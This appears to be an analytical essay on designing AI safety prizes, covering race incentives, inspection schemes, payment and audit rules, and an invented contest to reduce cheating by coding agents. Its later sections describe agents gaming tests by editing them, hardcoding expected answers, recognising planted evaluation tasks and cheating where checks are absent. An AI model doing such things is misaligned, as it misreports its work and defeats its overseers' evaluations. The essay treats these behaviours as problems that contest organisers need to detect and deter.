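Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A related model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has equilibria in which companies with very poor information about each other race until disaster is certain. No such equilibrium exists when each company can see exactly what the other is doing.

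Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found instead that danger grows as companies learn more about each other's capabilities. Companies in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react later. Real companies do react, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion, but a follower that learns its rival is only slightly ahead could still be tempted to cut corners on safety.

### How large a safety prize must be

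In the two-company example with *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, suppose a funder promises each company a payment of *b* if there is no disaster. Staying behind a fully careful leader is then worth 0.5 + *b* to the follower, while overtaking with a safety level of 0.8 is worth 0.8 × (1 + *b*). The follower stays behind only if *b* is at least 1.5, so the funder must promise each company one and a half times the value of winning the race.

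Paying for precautions directly would be much cheaper. A payment of 0.3 for keeping full precautions would be enough, because it raises the follower's payoff from 0.5 to the 0.8 it could get by overtaking. Offering this to both companies would cost 0.6 instead of 3. But the funder must be able to measure the precautions, and each company has a reason to exaggerate them.

In Gan's model, payments for good outcomes would also have to be enormous. Halving π from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. To achieve this, a funder would have to promise each of the three companies two thirds of the commercial prize if they avoid catastrophe, for a total of twice the commercial prize. The companies could get the same effect without a funder by agreeing that the winner would divide half the commercial prize equally among all three.

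For comparison, suppose the commercial prize is worth $300 billion. A company that arrives one month after two evenly matched rivals loses about 1.6 percentage points of its chance of winning, which is worth about $5 billion. A $20 million safety prize would cover the loss from about three hours of delay. This leaves out the company's own benefit from lower risk, but it shows why philanthropists can't expect to compensate companies for much delay.

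Paying only one company to slow down would achieve less than the company's size suggests. If one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

Companies may also respond to extra safety work by speeding up capability research. In Gan's model, when every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the share used for capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. Risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it falls to 4 percent if the companies use the same share for safety under a common rule. A small prize therefore has the best chance of working if it rewards conduct that costs a company little and makes restraint easier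 to verify.

### The ISPA prize for inspecting a rival

*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million from SFC, a public-interest organisation, for "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" (ISPA) inspections. The inspections cover dangers that arise before a model's release, such as its theft or its escape from a test environment. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests, showed that such an escape can happen.

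Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has promised at least $5 million. He will add up to $5 million more, apparently $1 for every $2 from other funders, which would explain the $20 million maximum.

Each inspection involves three organisations:

- **The independent supervisor** is a non-governmental body with expertise in auditing AI. It starts the inspection, has the main responsibility for it and acts on behalf of the public.
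- **The peer assistant** is another leading AI company. The supervisor hires it as a contractor to provide experts, computing power and AI systems.
- **The inspected company** agrees to the inspection in order to improve its security and earn trust.

The prize money is for non-governmental organisations. Yang's report gives no criteria for payment and names no judge, so it is unclear whether an organisation would win by completing an inspection, finding faults or getting them fixed. The criterion matters more than the size of the prize. An organisation could make a short visit and write a reassuring report if a completed inspection is enough, or fill its report with trivial faults if the prize depends on how many it finds.

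The inspected company can influence the result too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors they choose. Under ISPA the supervisor takes the initiative but still needs the company's consent. A company could refuse strict supervisors, or let a lenient one inspect only its best-protected buildings and oldest models.

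Using a rival as the assistant brings in people who know where to look. It could also give each company the information about the other that Fudenberg and Koh consider important for restraint. But two companies that inspect each other have a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may provoke one in return. To protect its trade secrets, a company may also keep its rival away from the systems that most need checking.

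The prize might also pay companies for something they have already promised to do. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that this voluntary agreement includes external audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). ISPA would add most by paying for checks that an auditor chosen by the company is unlikely to make, such as staging an unannounced theft of a dummy model to see whether anybody notices.

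Someone other than the main funder should choose the winners. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reports that Tallinn is an investor in Anthropic and has called for a moratorium on developing the most advanced models. If he chose the winners, critics could suspect him of bias for or against AI companies, even if his decision was fair.

### The AI Grand Challenges Act

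Three senators and two members of the House of Representatives support a bill that tries to separate the funding of government prizes from the judging (Office of Senator Cory Booker, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill would direct the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, to run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million. A competition on cancer would offer at least $10 million.

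Most of the subjects are uses of AI in fields such as health, energy and materials science. Some concern AI systems themselves, including reducing bias, tracing the origin of content and explaining how a system reaches its answers. The bill would reward solutions to these problems, not the way a company behaves.

The NSF would have to write a problem statement, targets, success metrics and validation protocols for each competition. It would consult other agencies, including DARPA and NIST, when choosing the problems. Deciding in advance how to test entries makes it harder to favour a particular entrant, but the metric can still be a poor one. The Deepfake Detection Challenge had a clear metric, yet its winner did little better than guessing on videos from the internet.

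The sponsors' summary does not mention held-out tests, disqualification rules or holdbacks, so protection against gaming would depend largely on how the NSF wrote the protocols. The NSF would also have to report to Congress on the winning entries and their benefits. This could reveal that a winning entry was useless, but probably only after the NSF had paid the prize.

The NSF could accept money from companies, as long as it ignored that support when choosing winners. That rule might not stop a donor from influencing the choice of problem or metric. A company whose product already did well on a particular test would gain a great deal if the NSF adopted that test.

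### Buying devices that limit data centres

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a fixed quantity of a product that does not exist yet, at a set price, if someone makes one that meets the specification. Delaney suggests using one for devices that would restrict existing data centres to inference (running AI models rather than training new ones). The AI Futures Project has argued for this conversion. Delaney also mentions a simpler prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality requirements.

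Suppose a funder promises to buy 10,000 devices at $5,000 each. Developing the device costs $20 million, and each one costs $2,000 to make. A successful developer earns $30 million from the sales after manufacturing costs, for a profit of $10 million. But if the chance of success is only 50 percent, the expected earnings are $15 million, less than the cost of development. The funder would have to offer more than $6,000 per device to make the attempt worthwhile.

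The funder's commitment to buy the devices removes the risk of poor sales, which cost Whirlpool most of its refrigerator prize. It also removes the evidence from ordinary sales that customers want the product. Data centre owners may not install the devices, so the funder should arrange for installation before promising to buy thousands.

Once a device is installed, the owner may have a strong motive to defeat it. A device could also meet a narrow specification and still allow much of the work of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A data centre limited to inference could produce the answers and send them elsewhere for the learning step. The funder could buy a few hundred devices first, pay experts to try to bypass them, and buy the rest only if the experts fail.

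IFP, an American think tank, recommends that philanthropists fund prize competitions for AI verification and that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, run them. People who did not fund the prizes would then make the technical judgements. Verification tools also cost far less than compensating companies for delay, and they could help a government enforce the same rule on every company.

### Paying for an outcome, a process or a product

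| What earns the money | Example | How a company could collect it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | A year without a serious incident | By being lucky or hiding incidents |
| A process | An inspection by an independent supervisor | By limiting what the inspectors see |
| A product | A device that restricts a data centre to inference | By selling a device that passes the tests but is easy to bypass |

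Paying for outcomes comes closest to what the funder wants, but it is a weak incentive because accidents are rare. Suppose a careless company has a 2 percent chance of a serious incident each year and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. If each gets $20 million for a year without an incident, the careless company collects 98 percent of the time. Becoming careful raises its expected payment by only $200,000, which may not pay for one more security engineer. If it has an incident and hides it, it keeps the full $20 million.

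Paying for a process rewards a careful company sooner and more reliably, but the value of the reward depends on the quality of the inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes assurance levels that distinguish brief audits from deeper ones. A funder could pay more for a higher level, so that a company that gives inspectors lasting access to its systems earns more than one that shows them only a few documents.

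A product is the easiest of the three to test before paying, and other companies can use it even if its maker behaves badly. But a device that limits training does not protect against model theft or a careless release. To address those dangers, a funder still has to pay for safe conduct and find inspectors the company cannot choose or influence.

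## How a safety prize can set criteria, judging and disqualification rules

The competitions in this table paid for very different things, but in each one entrants could score well without producing what the organiser wanted.

| Competition | Paid for | Proxy | Type of prize | Judge | Main gaming risk | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Kaggle contest | A model that predicts well | Accuracy or error on hidden answers | Rank | Automatic scoring | Tuning to the leaderboard or obtaining the answers | Separate held-out test, limited submissions |
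| Netflix Prize | Better film predictions | Error in stars | Threshold, then rank for 30 days | Automatic scoring | Adding costly methods for tiny gains | None |
| ARC Prize | A program that solves unfamiliar puzzles | Share of private puzzles solved | Threshold for the grand prize, rank for others | Automatic scoring, with judges for papers | Buying a score with computing power | Fixed hardware, no internet |
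| AI Cyber Challenge | Finding and repairing software flaws | Points for proofs and patches | Rank | Automatic tests and audits | Stopping a crash without fixing its cause | Tests against every team's proofs, ban on hiding flaws |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Tests on which larger models do worse | Falling accuracy and reviewers' ratings | Fixed sums at three levels | Reviewers | Choosing questions that large models happen to miss | Reruns on private models |
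| SafeBench | Safety benchmarks | Judges' ratings | Fixed sums at two levels | Four judges | Presenting a capability test as a safety test | A written criterion, with no measurement |
| ELK prize | Ideas for getting a model to report what it knows | Surviving known counterexamples | Threshold | The organiser's researchers | Adding complications to get round the list | Top prize only for new ideas |
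| Gray Swan's Arena | Attacks on AI agents | Harmful actions that an agent conceals | Shared pool, prizes for first finders | Automatic checks and an AI judge | Repeating one attack | No extra credit for the same model and task |

### Where the competitions agree and conflict

The first five organisers in the table all kept secret the material they used to judge entries, whether it was answers, puzzles, planted flaws or AI models. They differed more over how exact the rules should be.

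The US General Services Administration's *Prize and challenge toolkit* (2026), written for government agencies, says organisers cannot judge entries by any criterion missing from the announcement. DARPA, also a government agency, reserved the right to add rules at any time. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) says rules should stay fixed unless a change is essential to save the competition, and that entrants accept early changes more easily than late ones.

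A safety prize needs exact rules for anything that decides who gets paid or penalised. Judges can use discretion for qualities that nobody can measure yet, and the organiser can reward those with separate prizes. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* recommends special jury prizes for merits such as novelty and usability.

Organisers also have to decide how to divide the prize money. Concentrating it on the top entries encourages effort, but also gambling and gaming. One large prize makes sense if organisers will use only one system, and equal prizes if they want several independent solutions.

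Openness helps outsiders find hidden cheats in an entry, but it also lets entrants train on a test. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet, in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They accept that this rule prevents anyone from repeating the evaluation exactly. Nearly all of them work at Kaggle, which benefits when people value competitions, but the rule is sensible for any large prize. The organiser can publish practice tasks at the start and the final test after the award, unless the test questions themselves are dangerous.

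### Threshold, rank or graded payment

Suppose an ordinary AI agent takes a forbidden action in 20 percent of runs, and three entrants reduce this to 6, 4.9 and 1 percent. The choice of payment rule makes a large difference to what they earn:

| Payment rule | Entry at 6% | Entry at 4.9% | Entry at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: entries below 5% share $300,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Rank: the lowest rate wins $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
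| Graded: $6,000 for each percentage point removed | $84,000 | $90,600 | $114,000 |

The threshold gives the second entrant no reason to improve further, and luck could easily explain why it passed and the first entrant did not. The rank prize would pay the full $300,000 even if the three rates were 19, 18 and 17 percent. The graded payment avoids both problems but pays for every point gained by gaming. A reasonable default is to pay nothing until an entry reaches a minimum standard, and then pay more for further improvement.

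A pure threshold suits a goal that may take many years. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) describes an £8 million prize for a test that can distinguish bacterial from viral infections within an hour. The organiser did not know whether anyone would succeed, so it kept the contest open until a team met the threshold, almost a decade later.

Most safety prizes have more than one goal. Escalante and colleagues warn that if an organiser combines goals into one formula, entrants may improve one at the expense of the others. It is usually simpler to rank entries on one measure and make the other goals pass-or-fail requirements.

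### Minimum usefulness and gains beyond general capability

Usefulness should be one of those requirements. Suppose a chatbot competition gives 80 percent of the marks for refusing dangerous requests and 20 percent for answering harmless ones. A chatbot that refuses 75 percent of the dangerous requests and answers 95 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 95 = 79. It would lose to a useless chatbot that refuses every request, which scores 80.

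The organiser can prevent this by requiring each entrant's modified chatbot to answer at least 95 percent as many harmless requests as the original did. Some of these requests must resemble dangerous ones, like the teacher's question about the treaty against nerve agents. Otherwise, a chatbot could refuse every question about weapons and still meet the requirement by answering questions about recipes.

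The organiser also needs to check that an apparent improvement in safety isn't just an improvement in general capability. Suppose a coding agent solves 60 percent of its tasks honestly and cheats on half of the rest, so it cheats on 20 percent of all tasks. A more capable agent solves 80 percent honestly and also cheats on half of the rest. It cheats on only 10 percent of all tasks, but it is just as likely to cheat when it can't solve a task honestly.

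If all entrants must start from the same model, nobody can win by bringing a better one. The organiser can also measure cheating on tasks that no agent can solve, where extra skill doesn't help. When the prize is for a safety test, the organiser can check how closely the test's scores correlate with general capability, though a high correlation alone is not a good reason to reject the test.

### What a perfect test record proves

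Organisers may be tempted to require a perfect record for serious failures. If a system fails at a rate *r*, its chance of getting through *n* independent runs without a failure is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*rn*)

If a system fails on a fraction *r* of runs, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

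A clean record in 300 test runs is weaker evidence when many entrants compete. If 50 entrants each have a true failure rate of 1 percent, each has a 4.9 percent chance of a clean record, and there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them will get one. The organiser should therefore retest anyone who passes. A zero-failure rule can also reject good systems, since a system with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 runs.

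Repeating the same tasks adds less evidence than it seems to. If an agent always behaves the same way on a given task, ten runs on each of 30 tasks provide no more evidence than one run on each, and the bound rises to about 10 percent.

Ranking entrants takes more data than setting a bound. When entrants must sort examples into categories, Escalante and colleagues suggest testing them on at least 100/*E* examples, where *E* is the winner's expected error rate. If that rate is 1 percent, the test needs at least 10,000 examples, on which the winner would make 100 errors, give or take 10. They add that most countries legally require scientific contests to be games of skill, which gives organisers another reason to avoid tests that depend heavily on luck.

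### Testing and judging the finalists

A held-out test is safest if nobody writes it until the entries are final. The Konwinski Prize, a Kaggle contest for AI systems that fix software, froze the entries for three months and then tested them on problems that programmers had reported in the meantime. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), the plan for a contest at a machine-learning conference, combined several precautions: new private test material, no internet access and only a few submissions a day.

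Entrants can quickly exploit a public test set. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013) reports that someone labelled an entire one by hand within days of a contest's launch. Limits on submissions require identity checks, because entrants can get around them by opening extra accounts. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) describes a research team that used several sham accounts to tune its model to a private test set.

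Even a new test can leak its answers. In a Kaggle contest about detecting signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct answers, so entrants could read the answers from the timestamps. Escalante and colleagues recommend a trial run with volunteers, who then cannot enter the contest. An organiser should also run an unmodified system on the final test, because it may be easier or harder than the practice set.

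Rivals can find weaknesses that the organiser missed, but the rules should specify when competitors may attack each other's entries. GSA lists actions meant to destroy other entries as a reason to rule a competitor ineligible. A separate attack stage, in which every finalist faces the same attacks, lets rivals expose faults without sabotaging anyone's work.

People then need to examine the finalists, which can take a lot of work. When Zhang and colleagues tested two AI agents on the flaws from DARPA's contest, the agents' model fees were about $341, but checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks. GSA recommends at least three independent evaluations of each entry. Few safety prizes could manage that for thousands of entries, but most could for eight or ten finalists.

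GSA also advises organisers to deal with conflicts of interest before they appoint judges. AI safety is a small field, so a judge will often know some of the entrants. A judge who has recently worked with a finalist should not assess that finalist's entry, and the organiser should publish the judges' financial interests. Delaney suggests that AI company employees who fund a prize should let independent outsiders run it using clear criteria, which would reduce suspicion but not remove it.

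Losing entrants may challenge even a careful organiser's decision. One entrant who lost the Federal Trade Commission's contest to stop automated phone calls went to the Government Accountability Office and then to a federal court. The commission won, and GSA uses the case to show why judges should follow a written procedure. An organiser can make such disputes less likely by announcing provisional results and letting entrants appeal to people who took no part in the first decision.

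### How often audits must catch gaming

Suppose the prize is worth *V* and an honest entrant has a chance *p* of winning, so honest work is worth *pV* on average. Gaming raises the chance of winning to *p*′. The organiser audits every winner, catches gaming with probability *q* and takes the prize back. Gaming is then worth *p*′(1 − *q*)*V*, which is no better than honest work if

*q* ≥ 1 − *p*/*p*′

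If gaming raises an entrant's chance of winning from 10 to 40 percent, audits must catch it at least 75 percent of the time to remove the advantage. If a caught entrant also pays a penalty equal to the prize, gaming is worth *p*′(1 − 2*q*)*V*, where *p*′ is the chance of winning by gaming, *q* is the detection rate and *V* is the prize. The required detection rate then falls by half, to 37.5 percent.

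| Chance of winning by gaming (10% if honest) | Detection needed with forfeiture alone | Detection needed with an added penalty equal to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 43.8% |

The detection rate depends on how often the organiser audits and how good the audits are. If it audits half the winners and finds 80 percent of the gaming among them, *q* is only 40 percent. The formula also assumes that gaming costs as much as honest work. It often costs less, and then *q* has to be higher.

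Large penalties are hard to collect from a student or a small research group. A ban from future competitions is easier to enforce, but it deters only people who want to enter again.

Protecting honest entrants from false accusations also helps to deter gaming, because harsh but unreliable audits can reduce the expected reward for honest work. If an audit wrongly disqualifies 20 percent of honest winners, honest work is worth only 0.08*V* in the main example, and audits have to catch 80 percent of gaming, instead of 75 percent, to deter it.

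A holdback gives the organiser a second chance to catch gaming. Suppose the first audit catches 60 percent of it, which is not enough by itself. The organiser pays half the prize immediately and holds back the other half until a later check, which catches 80 percent of the gaming that the audit missed. Gaming is then worth

0.4 × 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)*V* = 0.096*V*

This is slightly less than the 0.1*V* from honest work. But honest winners also have to wait. GSA suggests seed funding at each stage of a contest, which would help teams that cannot afford to work unpaid.

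### "Spirit" clauses and rewards for reporting loopholes

No list of forbidden tricks is complete, so many organisers add a general clause to cover the rest. *NeurIPS Competition Instructions and Guide* (2022), for a contest about education, disqualifies teams that try to get round the contest's "spirit and intent", and lets the organisers decide what that means. This clause, like DARPA's, can leave honest entrants unsure what is allowed.

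A fairer clause would include a test that both sides can check. For example, the organiser could change details that shouldn't matter, such as file names or the wording of requests, and run the entry again. If the score drops sharply, the entry depended on those details. The organiser could then replace the old score with the new one, and reserve disqualification and penalties for entrants who broke a listed rule or concealed how their entry worked.

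Entrants should also be able to ask before the deadline whether a questionable method is within the rules, as DARPA allowed. GSA recommends sharing the answers with everyone, so that nobody gets private guidance.

Escalante and colleagues warn that large prizes can attract people who exploit loopholes without disclosing them. An organiser can pay for disclosure instead. If a loophole is reported and closed, the entrant who reported it can still compete honestly, so the reward needs to be at least

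(*p*′(1 − *q*) − *p*)*V*

With a $400,000 prize, the same chances of winning as before and audits that catch half of all gaming, the reward comes to $40,000. The best time to offer it is during a trial round, when the organiser can still correct the rules without wasting months of entrants' work.

### An illustration: a prize for reducing cheating by coding agents

The following prize and its figures are invented for illustration. The organiser has $2 million and wants methods that make coding agents cheat less when they cannot complete a task.

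| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| Three prizes of up to $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Ten grants of $20,000 for teams without funding | $200,000 |
| Two rewards of $40,000 for reporting loopholes | $80,000 |
| Tests, computing, reviewers and appeals | $520,000 |

The first version of the rules is as follows:

1. The organiser supplies an open model and the software that runs it as an agent. Teams submit code that retrains or supervises the agent within a fixed computing budget.
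2. Each team proves its members' identities and submits one final entry.
3. After the deadline, the organiser writes 600 programming tasks that can be solved and 400 that are impossible because of a planted mistake. The unmodified agent solves 420 of the solvable tasks and cheats on 160 of the impossible ones.
4. An agent cheats if it makes a task look finished by forbidden means, such as editing the tests or copying a stored answer. Admitting that it cannot do the task is not cheating. The organiser plants shortcuts in the impossible tasks, and a program counts how often agents take them.
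5. An entry must solve at least 399 of the solvable tasks, which is 95 percent of what the unmodified agent solves.
6. The three entries that reduce cheating most earn $8,000 for each percentage point of reduction above 50. An agent that cheats on 24 impossible tasks has reduced cheating by 85 percent and earns 35 × $8,000 = $280,000.
7. Winners receive half their money immediately. The other half depends on a new test six months later.
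8. The organiser disqualifies teams that store test material, contact the scoring system, enter under several identities or misdescribe their method. Teams can appeal to three people who did not judge the contest.

### Attacking and repairing the example

An entrant could cheat on tasks that aren't checked for cheating. Suppose a team trains its agent to give up whenever a task looks impossible. The agent no longer cheats on any impossible task, but it also gives up on 100 tasks it used to solve, leaving 320. It then cheats on 79 other solvable tasks to reach 399. The program finds no cheating, so the team earns the full $400,000. To prevent this, the organiser should plant shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks and never count a task as solved if the agent cheated on it. This entry would then have only 320 solved tasks and fail the usefulness requirement.

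Another team could train its agent to avoid the planted shortcuts and use subtler ones, such as code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Suppose the program detects 20 cheats on the impossible tasks and misses 60. Cheating appears to have fallen by 87.5 percent, which earns $300,000, but the true reduction is 50 percent, which would earn nothing. If the team would have earned $75,000 honestly, the organiser has to catch this trick at least 75 percent of the time to ensure that it pays no more on average than the honest method.

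The organiser can fix this by having people read 100 of the 380 impossible-task runs in which the program found no cheating. They should find about 16 hidden cheats, which suggests about 60 across all 380 runs. The organiser can then reduce the payment to zero without proving that anyone intended to deceive. Doing this for eight finalists costs $120,000 if three reviewers each spend half an hour on every run at $100 an hour.

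Reviewers will miss some cheats. If they spot only half, the estimated reduction is about 69 percent and the team still earns $150,000. The organiser should mix runs with known cheats into the review, measure how many the reviewers miss, and use that rate to correct the estimate. Reviewers also need a full record of each run, kept so that the agent could not have altered it.

An agent might also learn to recognise the organiser's impossible tasks. In the contest about extraterrestrial signals, the artificial signals used a less precise number format than the real recordings, which was enough to identify them. Planted mistakes in programming tasks could have a similar giveaway.

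To counter this, each of the eight finalists could write 25 more impossible tasks for the others. For each of its tasks, a team would earn $100 per rival agent that cheated, so these rewards would total at most $140,000 (200 tasks × 7 rivals × $100). The organiser would check that the tasks were fair, run the unmodified agent on them too, and base each entry's payment on the smaller of its reductions in cheating on the earlier tasks and the new ones. Two teams could agree to write easy tasks for each other, but they would still face the tasks from the other six.

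The two repairs cost up to $260,000, half the budget for running the contest. The other half has to pay for the organiser's tasks, computing and appeals.

The six-month test should use problems that programmers have reported since the award. If a winner that earned $280,000 now reduces cheating by only 70 percent, its result is worth $160,000. The winner has already received $140,000, so the organiser pays $20,000 more.

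An agent that recognises every kind of test could still pass all these checks. To make that harder, the organiser could ask volunteers to use the winning agents for ordinary work and occasionally insert an impossible task. The organiser could also apply the winning code to a second model that entrants have never seen, since a method that works on one open model may fail on a more capable one.
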